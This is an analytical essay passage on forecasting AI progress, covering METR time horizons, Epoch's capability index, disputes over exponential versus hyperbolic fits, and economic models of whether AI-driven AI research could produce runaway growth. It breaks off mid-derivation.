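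Hanson tried to test Yudkowsky's account against the past. As he read it, the largest accelerations should have come with natural selection and human culture, and the next largest with cells, sex, writing and science. He compared this with five dramatic events in the fossil record, from the first cells 3.8 billion years ago to the first animals 600 million years ago. None belonged in the first group, and at most two in the second. Humans, farming and industry also seemed to have raised growth by similar factors, although Yudkowsky gave humans a special status. Hanson doubted that writing had caused farming, since few early farmers could write and what people wrote did not help much with crops.

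Yudkowsky said Hanson had read too much into his theory. He argued that ordinary inventions could have huge effects by making many others possible, so a big jump did not require a change in the process that produces improvements. He also considered population and output poor measures of how fast that process worked. He accepted that farming mattered, because it allowed specialists and cities, which led to writing.

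These replies protect the theory from Hanson's test but also make it harder to confirm. If an ordinary invention can cause a large acceleration, and a change in the improving process may not show up in measured growth, almost any history will fit the theory. Yudkowsky was unsure how to classify DNA, and joked that "our abstractions are already breaking down". Hanson asked why anyone should expect a future change in the improving process to speed up growth if past ones had not clearly done so.

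Hanson's method is less well tested than it sounds. Economists have studied growth in many countries and industries, but they have very few examples of a jump from one growth mode to another. Experience with ordinary growth doesn't show that the jumps form a single series. Hanson was rightly cautious, giving a 25–50% chance that the series would not continue roughly as before.

### The outside view and the Lucas critique

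Yudkowsky returned to the dispute in his 2013 paper and connected it with two established ideas. One is the "outside view", a term from psychology for forecasting from the results of similar past cases while ignoring the details of the present one. For example, people asked when they will finish their Christmas shopping are usually too optimistic, and imagining the details makes them more so. They do better by recalling when they finished last year. Hanson wanted to forecast the next big change in growth this way, and warned that people would find excuses for calling it an exception.

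The economist Robert Lucas warned about such forecasts in 1976, in what is now called the Lucas critique. One of his examples was the Phillips curve, a measured trade-off between inflation and unemployment. The data came from years when the US central bank was trying to restrain inflation. When the bank accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers began to expect it, and the old trade-off shifted. Lucas concluded that economists should model the choices that produce a pattern, because the pattern may change when the conditions behind it do.

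Yudkowsky applied this to Moore's law. He had once asked Kurzweil why a chart continued the same trend past the point where $1,000 would buy a billion times the computing power of a human brain. Kurzweil replied that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky objected that the pace of Moore's law depends on how quickly engineers think. If the engineers ran on the chips they were designing, an 18-month doubling would be followed by one of 9 months, then 4.5, and speed would become infinite after 36 months. He did not believe this forecast, but the old pace would continue only if chip design became harder at the same rate as the designers became faster.

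Past data cannot settle the matter. As he pointed out in 2008, the record of Moore's law fits a rule based on the passage of time, rising investment, or the work of human researchers. These rules give the same predictions as long as researchers think at human speed, but different ones once machines do the research, which is the case the forecast is about.

The Lucas critique weakens every forecast based on a long-range curve, including those that point to a singularity. But it can't tell us whether a change in a trend's causes will speed the trend up or slow it down. World population followed a hyperbola while most parents were poor, then fell below that curve as incomes rose. Yudkowsky therefore needs a separate argument that faster and better-designed researchers would speed up progress. He has a plausible one, but it comes from reasoning about research and computers, and the history of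 life adds little support.

He also objected that people take different outside views. Kurzweil compares the arrival of superhuman AI with earlier progress in computing, and Hanson compares it with the arrival of farming and industry. One online commenter compared it with past beliefs in the coming of a new world, which the commenter said had a success rate of zero. Each comparison leads to a confident answer, and the historical record does not show which one to use. Choosing among them requires a view about causes, and the outside view was meant to avoid relying on one.

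Hanson's side still has force. People who reason from causes can always find a story that supports their preferred conclusion, and Yudkowsky grants that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data. The growth curves Yudkowsky lists also have many different shapes. World output has grown roughly exponentially, for example, while the pace of scientific discovery may be constant even as the number of papers grows. He concludes that we should not expect "some single grand law" to cover them all, and would instead look for a causal model that explains why the curves differ.

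### What remains without a single process

A weaker argument does not depend on a common unit or cause. Growth has sped up enormously several times, so a trend's long stability does not prove that it will continue.

It is a mistake to dismiss rapid AI progress only because nothing like it has happened before. Yudkowsky illustrates this with an imaginary sceptic who watches the first humans. The sceptic argues that animal brains have existed for hundreds of millions of years without designing any complex machinery, so there is no reason to expect it now. The reasoning is sensible, but humans went on to design complex machinery.

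But this argument supports a much weaker claim than a curve with an end date. It doesn't show when the next acceleration will come, how fast it will be or what will cause it. AI might not be involved, since the acceleration could come from a new source of energy or a change in biology. The argument also doesn't show whether growth would keep accelerating afterwards or settle at a new steady rate, as it largely did after the Industrial Revolution.

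A simple count of past jumps can't supply the missing probability either. Farming and industry make two in about 12,000 years, or roughly one chance in 60 per century. Adding the arrival of animal brains and of humans makes four in 600 million years, or about one chance in 1.5 million per century. These two estimates draw on the same few events but differ by a factor of more than 10,000. Hanson instead looks at how much growth has occurred since the last jump, and thinks another may already be due. The result depends on which events the forecaster counts and whether the forecaster measures the gaps between them in years or in growth. Making those choices again requires a theory of what causes the jumps.

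## Which curve fits the record of AI systems, and how far can it be extended?

Trend extrapolation needs only one quantity measured the same way for several years, so it doesn't require deciding which events in the history of life count as jumps. For AI systems, forecasters most often use the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025. Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially since 2019, and faster since 2024. But the record is only about seven years long, and more than one kind of curve fits it.

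### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. For some tasks METR has only an expert's estimate.
2. An AI agent, which is a model with software that lets it use tools, attempts each task six times.
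3. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the agent's chance of success on tasks of different lengths. The time horizon is the length at which this curve crosses 50%.

The fitted curve has a simple form:

log-odds of success = a − b × log₂(d)

Here d is the length of the task in minutes, a is the log-odds of success on a one-minute task, and b is how much the log-odds fall each time the length doubles. At 50% success the log-odds are zero, so the horizon is 2^(a/b) minutes. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, a is about 4.1 and b is about 0.58. These rounded values give a horizon of 134 minutes, compared with METR's exact figure of 137. At 80% success, the same curve gives a horizon of about 26 minutes.

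The horizon is measured by how long tasks take people, not how long an AI works on them. Agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. An AI can also fail tasks shorter than its horizon. Among tasks that take a person between an hour and a half and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. The professionals timed on them start without background knowledge of the project, so their times are closer to those of a new freelancer than to those of an experienced employee.

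### The doubling time has fallen

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that time horizons doubled every seven months from 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. Doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by 3.3 each year, and doubling every four months by eight. ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gives a doubling time of about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

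In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a larger set of tasks, and most results fell within the earlier margins of error. According to an outside analysis of the new figures, horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, doubling every three and a half months, compared with about threefold a year before 2024.

Forecasts based on the longer trend soon looked too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a forecast she made that January, when the record was about five hours, held by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and she guessed 24 to allow for a possible speed-up. Within two months, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released ten weeks after Opus 4.5, and she already thought her forecast was much too low.

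The figure of 12 hours is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because Opus 4.6 could do nearly all of METR's tasks and few were hard enough to show its limit. Compared with GPT-5's horizon six months earlier, it implies a doubling time of about two and a half months, though this could have been anything from just over one month to five. Two models are a poor basis for a trend, but even five months is shorter than the original doubling time of seven months.

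In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Its next large update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), added more difficult tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some of these would take people far longer than any in the original set. Performance on tasks that a computer can check was still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that needed judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful.

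### How reliable the trend is

The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a consistent error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. An error that affects all tasks equally shifts every point on the chart together without changing the slope. The slope would change if METR had hired better people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for that.

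Doubling the horizon is also harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long hardly differ in difficulty for an AI. Above and below that range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the length. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models passed through the easy range at about the time the trend first seemed to speed up. However, the easy range cannot explain the fast growth since GPT-5, whose horizon was already well above 30 minutes.

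METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, but from less reliable data. The horizons in those fields can be much longer or shorter than in software. METR expects horizons to differ by a factor of a thousand or more across all economically valuable work.

### Epoch's index

A single set of tasks eventually becomes too easy, so the research group Epoch AI combines scores from many tests in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses the following model:

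score = S(slope × (capability − difficulty))

S is a standard S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a test scores 50%. If the slope is 1, one extra unit of capability brings the score to 73% and two bring it to 88%. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so it can compare an old model with a new one even if they were never scored on the same test. The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary, and Epoch currently sets them so that GPT-5 has a capability of 150.

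The record on this index rose in a nearly straight line until the middle of 2024, and in another about twice as steep afterwards. In late 2026 the blogger nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of short posts, that the overall record obscures differences between companies. OpenAI's models began improving faster in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's did not until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. Each company seems to have sped up only once, and nostalgebraist suspects that both did so by adopting the same training method. If progress were feeding on itself, one might expect the leading models to have sped up twice, to four times the original pace.

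Hanson and Roodman faced the same choice with economic history, as did Nordhaus with computers. If growth speeds up once and then holds steady, a single curve drawn through the whole record will bend upward even though the growth is not hyperbolic. The evidence is noisy, but so far the index looks more like two growth modes than continuous acceleration.

The newest models have the highest ECI scores but still cannot replace the people who maintain the index. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the two highest ECI scores.

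### Benchmarks and real work

Naam (2026) makes a broader version of this complaint in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He used ECI scores to estimate METR-style horizons at 80% success, then compared these estimates with the same models' performance on real work inside two AI companies. The estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found and 41 times as long as the one Google found. Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations had predicted.

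Part of the gap comes from the choice of 80%. Suppose 15% of real tasks are impossible for reasons unrelated to length, such as wrong instructions or a missing file. On GPT-5's curve, the 80% horizon would then fall from 26 minutes to about 5, while the 50% horizon would fall only from 134 minutes to about 88. Naam's benchmark figures are also extrapolations, since they convert one measure into another and go beyond the lengths METR could test reliably. But these points do not remove the gap, and METR itself found that agents do worse on messier tasks. The horizon measures progress on well-specified software tasks, so forecasting when AI will do a whole job requires additional evidence.

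### A measure that did break in 2026

A language model learns to predict text before a company trains it to do tasks. The error in its predictions is the pretraining loss, so lower is better. In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on some of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

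The steep part of the curve could be the start of runaway progress or the result of an earlier delay. gw (2026) argues for the second explanation in *gw's Shortform*, claiming that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up this stage of training, so two years of ordinary improvements arrived at once when it succeeded. If that is right, the steep part makes up for the flat part before it, and extending the steep part would be a mistake.

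The break also does not appear in ECI or in METR's own capability index. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, a skill that loss does not measure.

More generally, loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and the training rewards success, as Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of the figures he gives for OpenAI's models:

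| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The first two models have the same loss, but their scores differ by more than 15 points. GPT-4.5 has by far the lowest loss but scores below o1 and o3. Someone who tracked only loss would have missed most of the progress in 2024 and then seen a dramatic acceleration in 2026.

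### The 2025 dispute over a hyperbola

After METR published its result for GPT-5, a post on an online forum claimed that a hyperbola fitted the time horizons better than an exponential. It used this curve:

horizon = C / (end date − present date)^q

In Ord's equation, r equals 1 + 1/q. The simple hyperbola has q = 1 and r = 2, and larger values of q make the curve more like an exponential. The total squared error was 0.21 with q = 2 and 1.29 with an exponential.

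Another user read the code and found that the post had fitted the hyperbola by minimising errors in the horizons themselves, but the exponential by minimising errors in their logarithms. Fitting to logarithms treats a 10% error as equally serious for a two-minute horizon and a two-hour one, so it allows errors of many minutes on the longest horizons. Those few large errors then dominated the total by which the post judged both curves.

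When the critic fitted both curves to the horizons themselves, the exponential had an error of 0.11, about half that of the hyperbola. When the critic fitted both to the logarithms, the exponential again fit better, by a wider margin. The first author accepted the correction. METR had reached the same conclusion with models released up to March 2025.

In the original post, the hyperbola's error kept falling as q rose, all the way to q = 40, where r is 1.025, so the data already favored a curve close to an exponential. The post ruled out large values of q because similar exponents in physics are usually around 1. The hyperbola's end date also depended almost entirely on q. It fell in November 2025 for q = 1, May 2026 for q = 2, November 2026 for q = 3 and May 2027 for q = 4. The first three dates have passed. METR's measurements did become unreliable in May 2026, but only because METR had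 run out of sufficiently long tasks.

The critic did not claim to have shown that growth would stay exponential. A doubly exponential curve fitted about as well as the exponential one and predicted much faster growth. An S-curve, which has more adjustable numbers, fitted slightly better and predicted much slower growth.

In Pedersen's essay *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, the only measure of AI progress that curved upward was a count of research papers. Such a count depends on how many people work in a field and what they find exciting, so its growth is weak evidence about what AI systems can do.

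### Comparing AI with fallible people

A later post made a better case for a hyperbola by changing what it measured. People also fail more often at longer tasks. In METR's data their success falls to about 22% on 16-hour tasks. The post therefore looked for the length at which an AI and a person are equally reliable. If each has a success curve of the form above, the two curves cross at this length:

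log₂(length) = (a of the AI − a of people) / (b of the AI − b of people)

For people, a is about 2.55 and b about 0.39, so GPT-5 was more reliable than METR's human testers on tasks of up to about four and a half hours. When an AI's b falls to the human value, the denominator is zero and this measure becomes infinite, even though b is still above zero. On a statistical test that penalizes extra adjustable numbers, the hyperbola did better than the exponential for this measure but worse for METR's usual one. The result depended heavily on which early models the post included.

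Claude Opus 4.5 then nearly reached the human value, with a b of about 0.40. Its horizon on this measure was 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years, compared with 440 minutes for an OpenAI model released shortly before it. The author warned against taking the figure literally. METR's human testers had little incentive to finish the hardest tasks, so the author also tried assuming that better-motivated people would succeed at half of the 16-hour tasks. Under that assumption, Opus 4.5's horizon fell to 36 minutes.

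One assumption about people changes this measure from 800,000 years to half an hour, so the measure cannot give a useful date. But the post is right that a finite date is possible, since an AI that catches up with people would normally do so on a particular day. This kind of singularity means only that an AI has become as reliable as METR's testers on tasks of every length.

### Why the shape depends on the scale

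METR's ordinary horizon could also become infinite while an agent's ability remained limited. Suppose an agent has a fixed chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute's worth of human work. If the chance is 1%, the agent has even odds of completing a 69-minute task. If it is 0.1%, the horizon is about 690 minutes. If engineers reduce the chance by the same amount every year, it will fall in a straight line and reach zero on a definite date. The horizon is a constant divided by that chance, so it will follow the simple hyperbola exactly and become infinite on the same date. The agent would then be perfectly reliable on well-specified software tasks, which would be very valuable but would not by itself enable it to choose a good research question.

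Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability* (2026) that everyone can agree that one model is better than another, but there is no agreed unit for how much better. If I get six out of ten on a maths test and you get four, I am probably better at maths, but not 50% better. If we compare our odds of a correct answer instead, mine are 3 to 2 and yours are 2 to 3, which makes me 2.25 times as good, but neither number measures mathematical ability itself.

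Chess ratings are the clearest case, since a steady gain in Elo points is an exponential gain in the odds of winning. Even for chess, Lewis doubts that the odds capture everything people mean by skill. The best programs never lose to a human player, so their odds of winning have no limit, but few people would call them infinitely better at chess. They avoid the mistakes that people eventually make. The best programs would almost always draw against each other from the normal starting position, so organizers start their games from unbalanced ones. The choice of starting position therefore changes how large the gap between two programs seems.

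Lewis describes ECI and the time horizon as essentially the same trend plotted on different vertical axes. The horizon is roughly ten raised to a multiple of the model's total score on METR's tasks, so horizons rise exponentially when scores rise linearly. The slope of ECI doubled in 2024, which should have halved the doubling time of horizons, and roughly did. Treating the horizon as a literal measure of ability has the odd implication that the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, from about 5 hours to 12, was larger than all previous progress in AI combined.

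The agreement between the two measures is also weaker evidence than it seems. People who design tests want to distinguish among current models, so the tests change along with the models. Lewis thinks this could have produced an apparent acceleration in both measures in 2024. The new models also became more useful in practice, which makes the acceleration easier to believe, but he is right that two measures with the same weakness cannot confirm each other.

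A forecaster can ask when an AI will first complete a particular month-long project, or pass a test that AI systems now fail, without choosing a scale for ability. But a claim that ability itself is "growing exponentially" or "heading for a singularity" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the unit.

### The S-curve objection

Modis, whose milestone forecasts follow a bell curve, treats exponential growth as the early part of an S-curve. He must be right that growth will eventually slow, because no quantity in the real world can keep doubling forever, but forecasters disagree about when that will happen.

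Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons and estimated that growth had already passed the inflection point, where it stops speeding up and starts slowing down. METR rejects such fits because it has seen no sign of slowing, and without that sign, small changes in the data can greatly change the estimated ceiling.

Later models provide a rough check on the S-curve fit. A symmetric S-curve levels off at twice the height of its inflection point. The record at the beginning of 2026 was about five hours, so if the horizons had already passed their inflection, the ceiling should have been about ten hours or less. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but the lower end of its interval, 5.3 hours, was below that ceiling, so that model alone did not refute the S-curve. Within months, the best models were reaching the limit of METR's tasks, and it needed longer ones.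 Growth was still exponential after METR added them in November, so the inflection had not happened when the fit put it.

In May 2026, Scott Alexander replied to arguments for a plateau by pointing out that people often announce one too early. That is a good reason to distrust a date taken from the curve alone, but not to expect growth to continue indefinitely. The speed of airliners and the growth rate of the world population did level off, and anyone who predicted this in the 1960s was right. People who predict a plateau in AI need to identify what will run out.

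### What keeps the trend going

The usual explanation for the trend is growth in effective compute. Genewein and colleagues calculate that effective compute grows 11.25-fold each year. On a logarithmic scale, better algorithms account for about 45% of that growth, and cheaper hardware and higher spending account for the rest.

Kaplan gives algorithms a larger share, writing that they have dominated the growth in what models can do in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the best available at the time. Outsiders have usually overestimated how much computing it used. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it for experiments. His account draws on inside knowledge, but it describes only one company.

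Each of the three sources of growth could slow for its own reasons. Spending has the clearest limit. If an industry spent $100 billion a year and its spending kept growing 2.5-fold annually, the recent rate, it would spend over $600 billion a year after two years and nearly $10 trillion after five, which is close to a tenth of the world economy. If spending stopped growing and the other two trends continued, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year instead of 11.25-fold. If progress follows the logarithm of effective compute, it would fall to 62% of its former pace, and a four-month doubling time would lengthen to about six and a half months. The slowdown could be larger, because less growth in spending would also mean fewer experiments and so slower progress in algorithms.

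Some of the recent speed may also come from scaling up reinforcement learning from a small share of companies' computing, which they can do only once. A company that uses 1% of its computing for reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold with little added spending, but once the share reaches half, it can grow only as fast as the total budget. If this explains the faster trend since 2024, the pace should fall back in 2026 or 2027. METR's November update does not point to such a slowdown, but this explanation doesn't predict one by then.

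Algorithms are the hardest to predict, and if Kaplan is right they matter most. A forecaster can estimate next year's computing power from the data centres under construction, but has no similar way to estimate next year's discoveries. Reasoning models replaced a method whose gains had become expensive. Anyone who extends the trend for many years has to assume that further methods will arrive in time, as Kurzweil does for computing. Trend extrapolation therefore still assumes that the cause of the trend will last, but the assumption is smaller because it covers fewer years and has parts that people can check separately.

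### How far ahead the trend is useful

The choice of curve affects forecasts for next year, and affects those for the next decade far more. The table assumes that the horizon is now 16 hours and compares an S-curve at its inflection point, exponentials with METR's original and more recent doubling times, and a hyperbola with q = 3. The S-curve and the hyperbola both initially grow as fast as an exponential that doubles every four months.

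| Time from now | S-curve | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 32 hours | 52 hours | 130 hours | 550 hours |
| 2 years | 32 hours | 170 hours | 1,000 hours | Infinite |
| 5 years | 32 hours | 6,100 hours | 520,000 hours | Infinite |

After five years, one exponential gives about three years of work and the other about 260, assuming a working year of 2,000 hours. The two differ by a factor of 2.4 after one year, about the same as the possible error in the horizons themselves. The difference grows to a factor of six after two years and 86 after five.

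A forecast one or two years ahead is therefore defensible if it gives a range and applies to tasks like those METR uses. Companies have already committed much of the spending for that period, and the faster trend has lasted only about two and a half years. Cotra's experience suggests the range should be wide even then. A five-year forecast depends on how long spending can grow, whether new training methods appear, and how much AI research the systems do themselves, and the fitted curve contains no information about these.

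## Could AI that improves AI produce runaway growth?

The case for runaway progress can start with AI research itself instead of cells, stone tools and population. If AI can do AI research, better systems will do more of it, and their discoveries will lead to even better systems. This argument relies on a feedback loop in a single industry, so it doesn't depend on a law that covers four billion years. Researchers can also write the loop as an equation and try to measure its parts.

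### Good's argument and Solomonoff's example

The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

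Ord points out that this process has to repeat, with each machine designing a successor that is better at design than itself. But repetition alone doesn't guarantee an explosion. If each improvement were half the size of the one before, the total improvement would never exceed twice the first, however many machines followed.

In 1985, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff calculated how fast the loop could run. Suppose human engineers double the speed of computers every two years, and AI then takes over their work. The first doubling still takes two years. The AI engineers then run on computers that are twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that takes half a year. If the times keep halving, they add up to four years, at which point computing speed would become infinite. Yudkowsky's example of chip designers who run on their own chips works the same way.

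Moravec later found that a singularity doesn't require speed to double with each generation of machines. It would also follow if speed rose with the square of the generation's number. Successive generations would then take 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on times as long as the first, and these fractions have a finite sum. If speed rose only in proportion to the generation's number, the fractions would be 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, whose sum is infinite, so there would be no singularity.

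Solomonoff's example assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thought and that only thinking takes time. Neither assumption is true of chips. By the eleventh doubling, the AI engineers would have about 17 hours to design new chips, manufacture them and start running on them.

### When does the loop run away?

Modern models drop the assumption that every doubling is equally hard. Many start from an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995:

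dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

- **A** is the level of technology. For AI, it usually means how efficiently software uses computing power.
- **L** is the number of researchers.
- **δ** is how productive each researcher is.
- **λ** is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.7, twice as many researchers produce only about 1.6 times as much.
- **β** is above 0 and measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

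With a fixed number of researchers, A grows more slowly than exponentially, because its exponent is below 1. AI changes this by making the number of researchers depend on A. If C is the computing power available for research, and software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. So L = C × A, and the equation becomes:

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

If C stays fixed, this is Ord's growth equation with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth reaches a singularity if λ is greater than β, that is, if the extra researchers more than make up for ideas getting harder to find. The mechanism resembles Kremer's loop between people and ideas, with copies of software in place of births.

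The table compares two made-up cases in which software efficiency first doubles in six months.

| | λ = 0.7, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.7, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent of A | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Each doubling, compared with the last | 13% shorter | 15% longer |
| Time to a thousandfold gain | About 3 years | About 10 years |
| Long-run result | Singularity just before year 4 | Growth keeps slowing |

A modest difference in β can therefore determine whether progress explodes or slows down, though both cases bring very large gains within a decade. The slowdown also depends on hardware staying fixed. If computing power kept growing at a steady percentage rate, software in the second case would eventually grow exponentially, doubling 3.5 times for each doubling of computing power.

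Ord notes that this equation describes growth in the number of AI researchers, not in their intelligence, and suggests calling the result a "labour explosion". He sees it as a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent when that was more useful.

### Eth and Davidson's estimates

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson tried to estimate whether AI research is above the threshold. They considered a future in which AI does all AI research but nobody adds computing power, so progress has to come from better software.

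They explain the threshold with a toy model in which AI researchers write papers. One AI writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double its efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two AIs. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last (2, 6, 18), the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes only 50% more papers than the last (2, 3, 4.5), the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress in the model becomes infinite after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress slows only if the number of papers needed more than doubles each time.

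Eth and Davidson apply this to real research by asking how many times software improves twofold when the total research effort so far doubles. This number, which they call the returns to research, corresponds to λ/β in Jones's equation, so progress accelerates if it is above 1. They also guess that software efficiency, which was doubling about every six months, would double every month or two once AI did all the research. The next table shows the effect of different returns if the first doubling took one month.

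| Returns to research | Each doubling, compared with the last | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Twice as long | 13-fold gain in a year |
| 0.7 | 35% longer | About 46-fold gain in a year |
| 2 | 29% shorter | Singularity after about 3.4 months |
| 3 | 37% shorter | Singularity after about 2.7 months |

The best evidence comes from image recognition, where Epoch AI compared gains in efficiency with growth in the number of researchers. Its central estimate of the returns for image recognition was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems.

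Eth and Davidson raised these figures to a best guess of 1 to 4 because the figures leave out some kinds of progress, such as better ways to use a trained model and entirely new abilities. They then lowered that estimate to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had ever more computing power for their experiments. They conclude that an explosion is "at least decently likely" if hardware stays fixed and people do not intervene, but that nobody can be confident either way.

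Their caution is justified, since the final range includes both a 13-fold gain in a year and a singularity within four months. The adjustments are also judgements, and each could move the estimate across the threshold. The image recognition data use the number of researchers in the field, which is a crude measure of their effort. Epoch also studied how cheaply people could train a system, whereas the number of AI systems a company can use as researchers depends on how cheaply it can run them.

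The effect of fixed hardware is especially uncertain. Eth and Davidson argue that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Researchers can also learn from small experiments. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. But past researchers may have found easy improvements each time larger computers let them try something new. Without larger computers, researchers would have to keep searching at a scale that others had already explored.

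### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad argues that it is extraordinary to claim growth will accelerate for a long time, and that the claim requires unusually strong evidence. Many who make it expect AI to become hundreds or thousands of times as intelligent as people, so growth would have to keep accelerating over an enormous range. He cites a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

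Thorstad thinks evidence from a single period can't support such a claim. He criticizes the philosopher David Chalmers for relying on the example of Alan Turing. Chalmers argued that Turing's fairly small advantage in design ability over an average person made the difference between producing a computer and producing nothing important. Thorstad replies that this was the very beginning of computing, when nobody had yet made the easy discoveries. Turing also had contemporaries who were more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing such machines, so greater intelligence need not bring greater design ability.

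Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, drug companies won US approval for more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research, after adjusting for inflation. By the 2000s, they won approval for less than one. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. He argues that the difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so AI researchers would face it too.

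Thorstad is probably right that ideas get harder to find, but Jones's equation already includes this effect as β. An explosion can still happen if the number of researchers grows fast enough. In Thorstad's own example, computer chips, research productivity fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, so keeping up the pace of improvement took about 18 times as much effort, or roughly four doublings. Over the same period, transistor counts doubled about 21 times. That implies returns of around five, well above the threshold, and Eth and Davidson give a similar figure for AI chips. If chips had been able to do all the work of improving themselves, falling productivity would not have prevented runaway growth.

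Chips could not do all of that work, because people also had to build factories. This makes Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks harder to answer. If AI speeds up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the remaining tenth, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. In AI research, the slow part might be running large experiments or building data centres. Jones's equation leaves out such bottlenecks, because it assumes that adding researchers always speeds up progress, however many there already are.

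Thorstad also argues that returns measured today cannot show that growth will last. Eth and Davidson accept that returns must eventually fall below 1, since a fixed set of chips can do only so much. They see no reason to expect this limit to be just above human ability, because evolution did not produce the best possible brain. That is a reasonable argument that some improvement is possible, but it does not show how much AI researchers could achieve before progress slowed.

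### Ord's result about time

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, so even the smallest gain immediately speeds up the next one. Real feedback loops work in steps. When a microphone stands 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to travel between them. In AI research, each step can take months or years, because a company has to design, train and test a model before that model can help build its successor.

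Ord shows that this delay changes the mathematics. Take the equation dA/dt = A², with A starting at 1 and time in years. In the continuous version, A becomes infinite after one year. Now suppose that the gain arrives only once a year:

next A = A + A²

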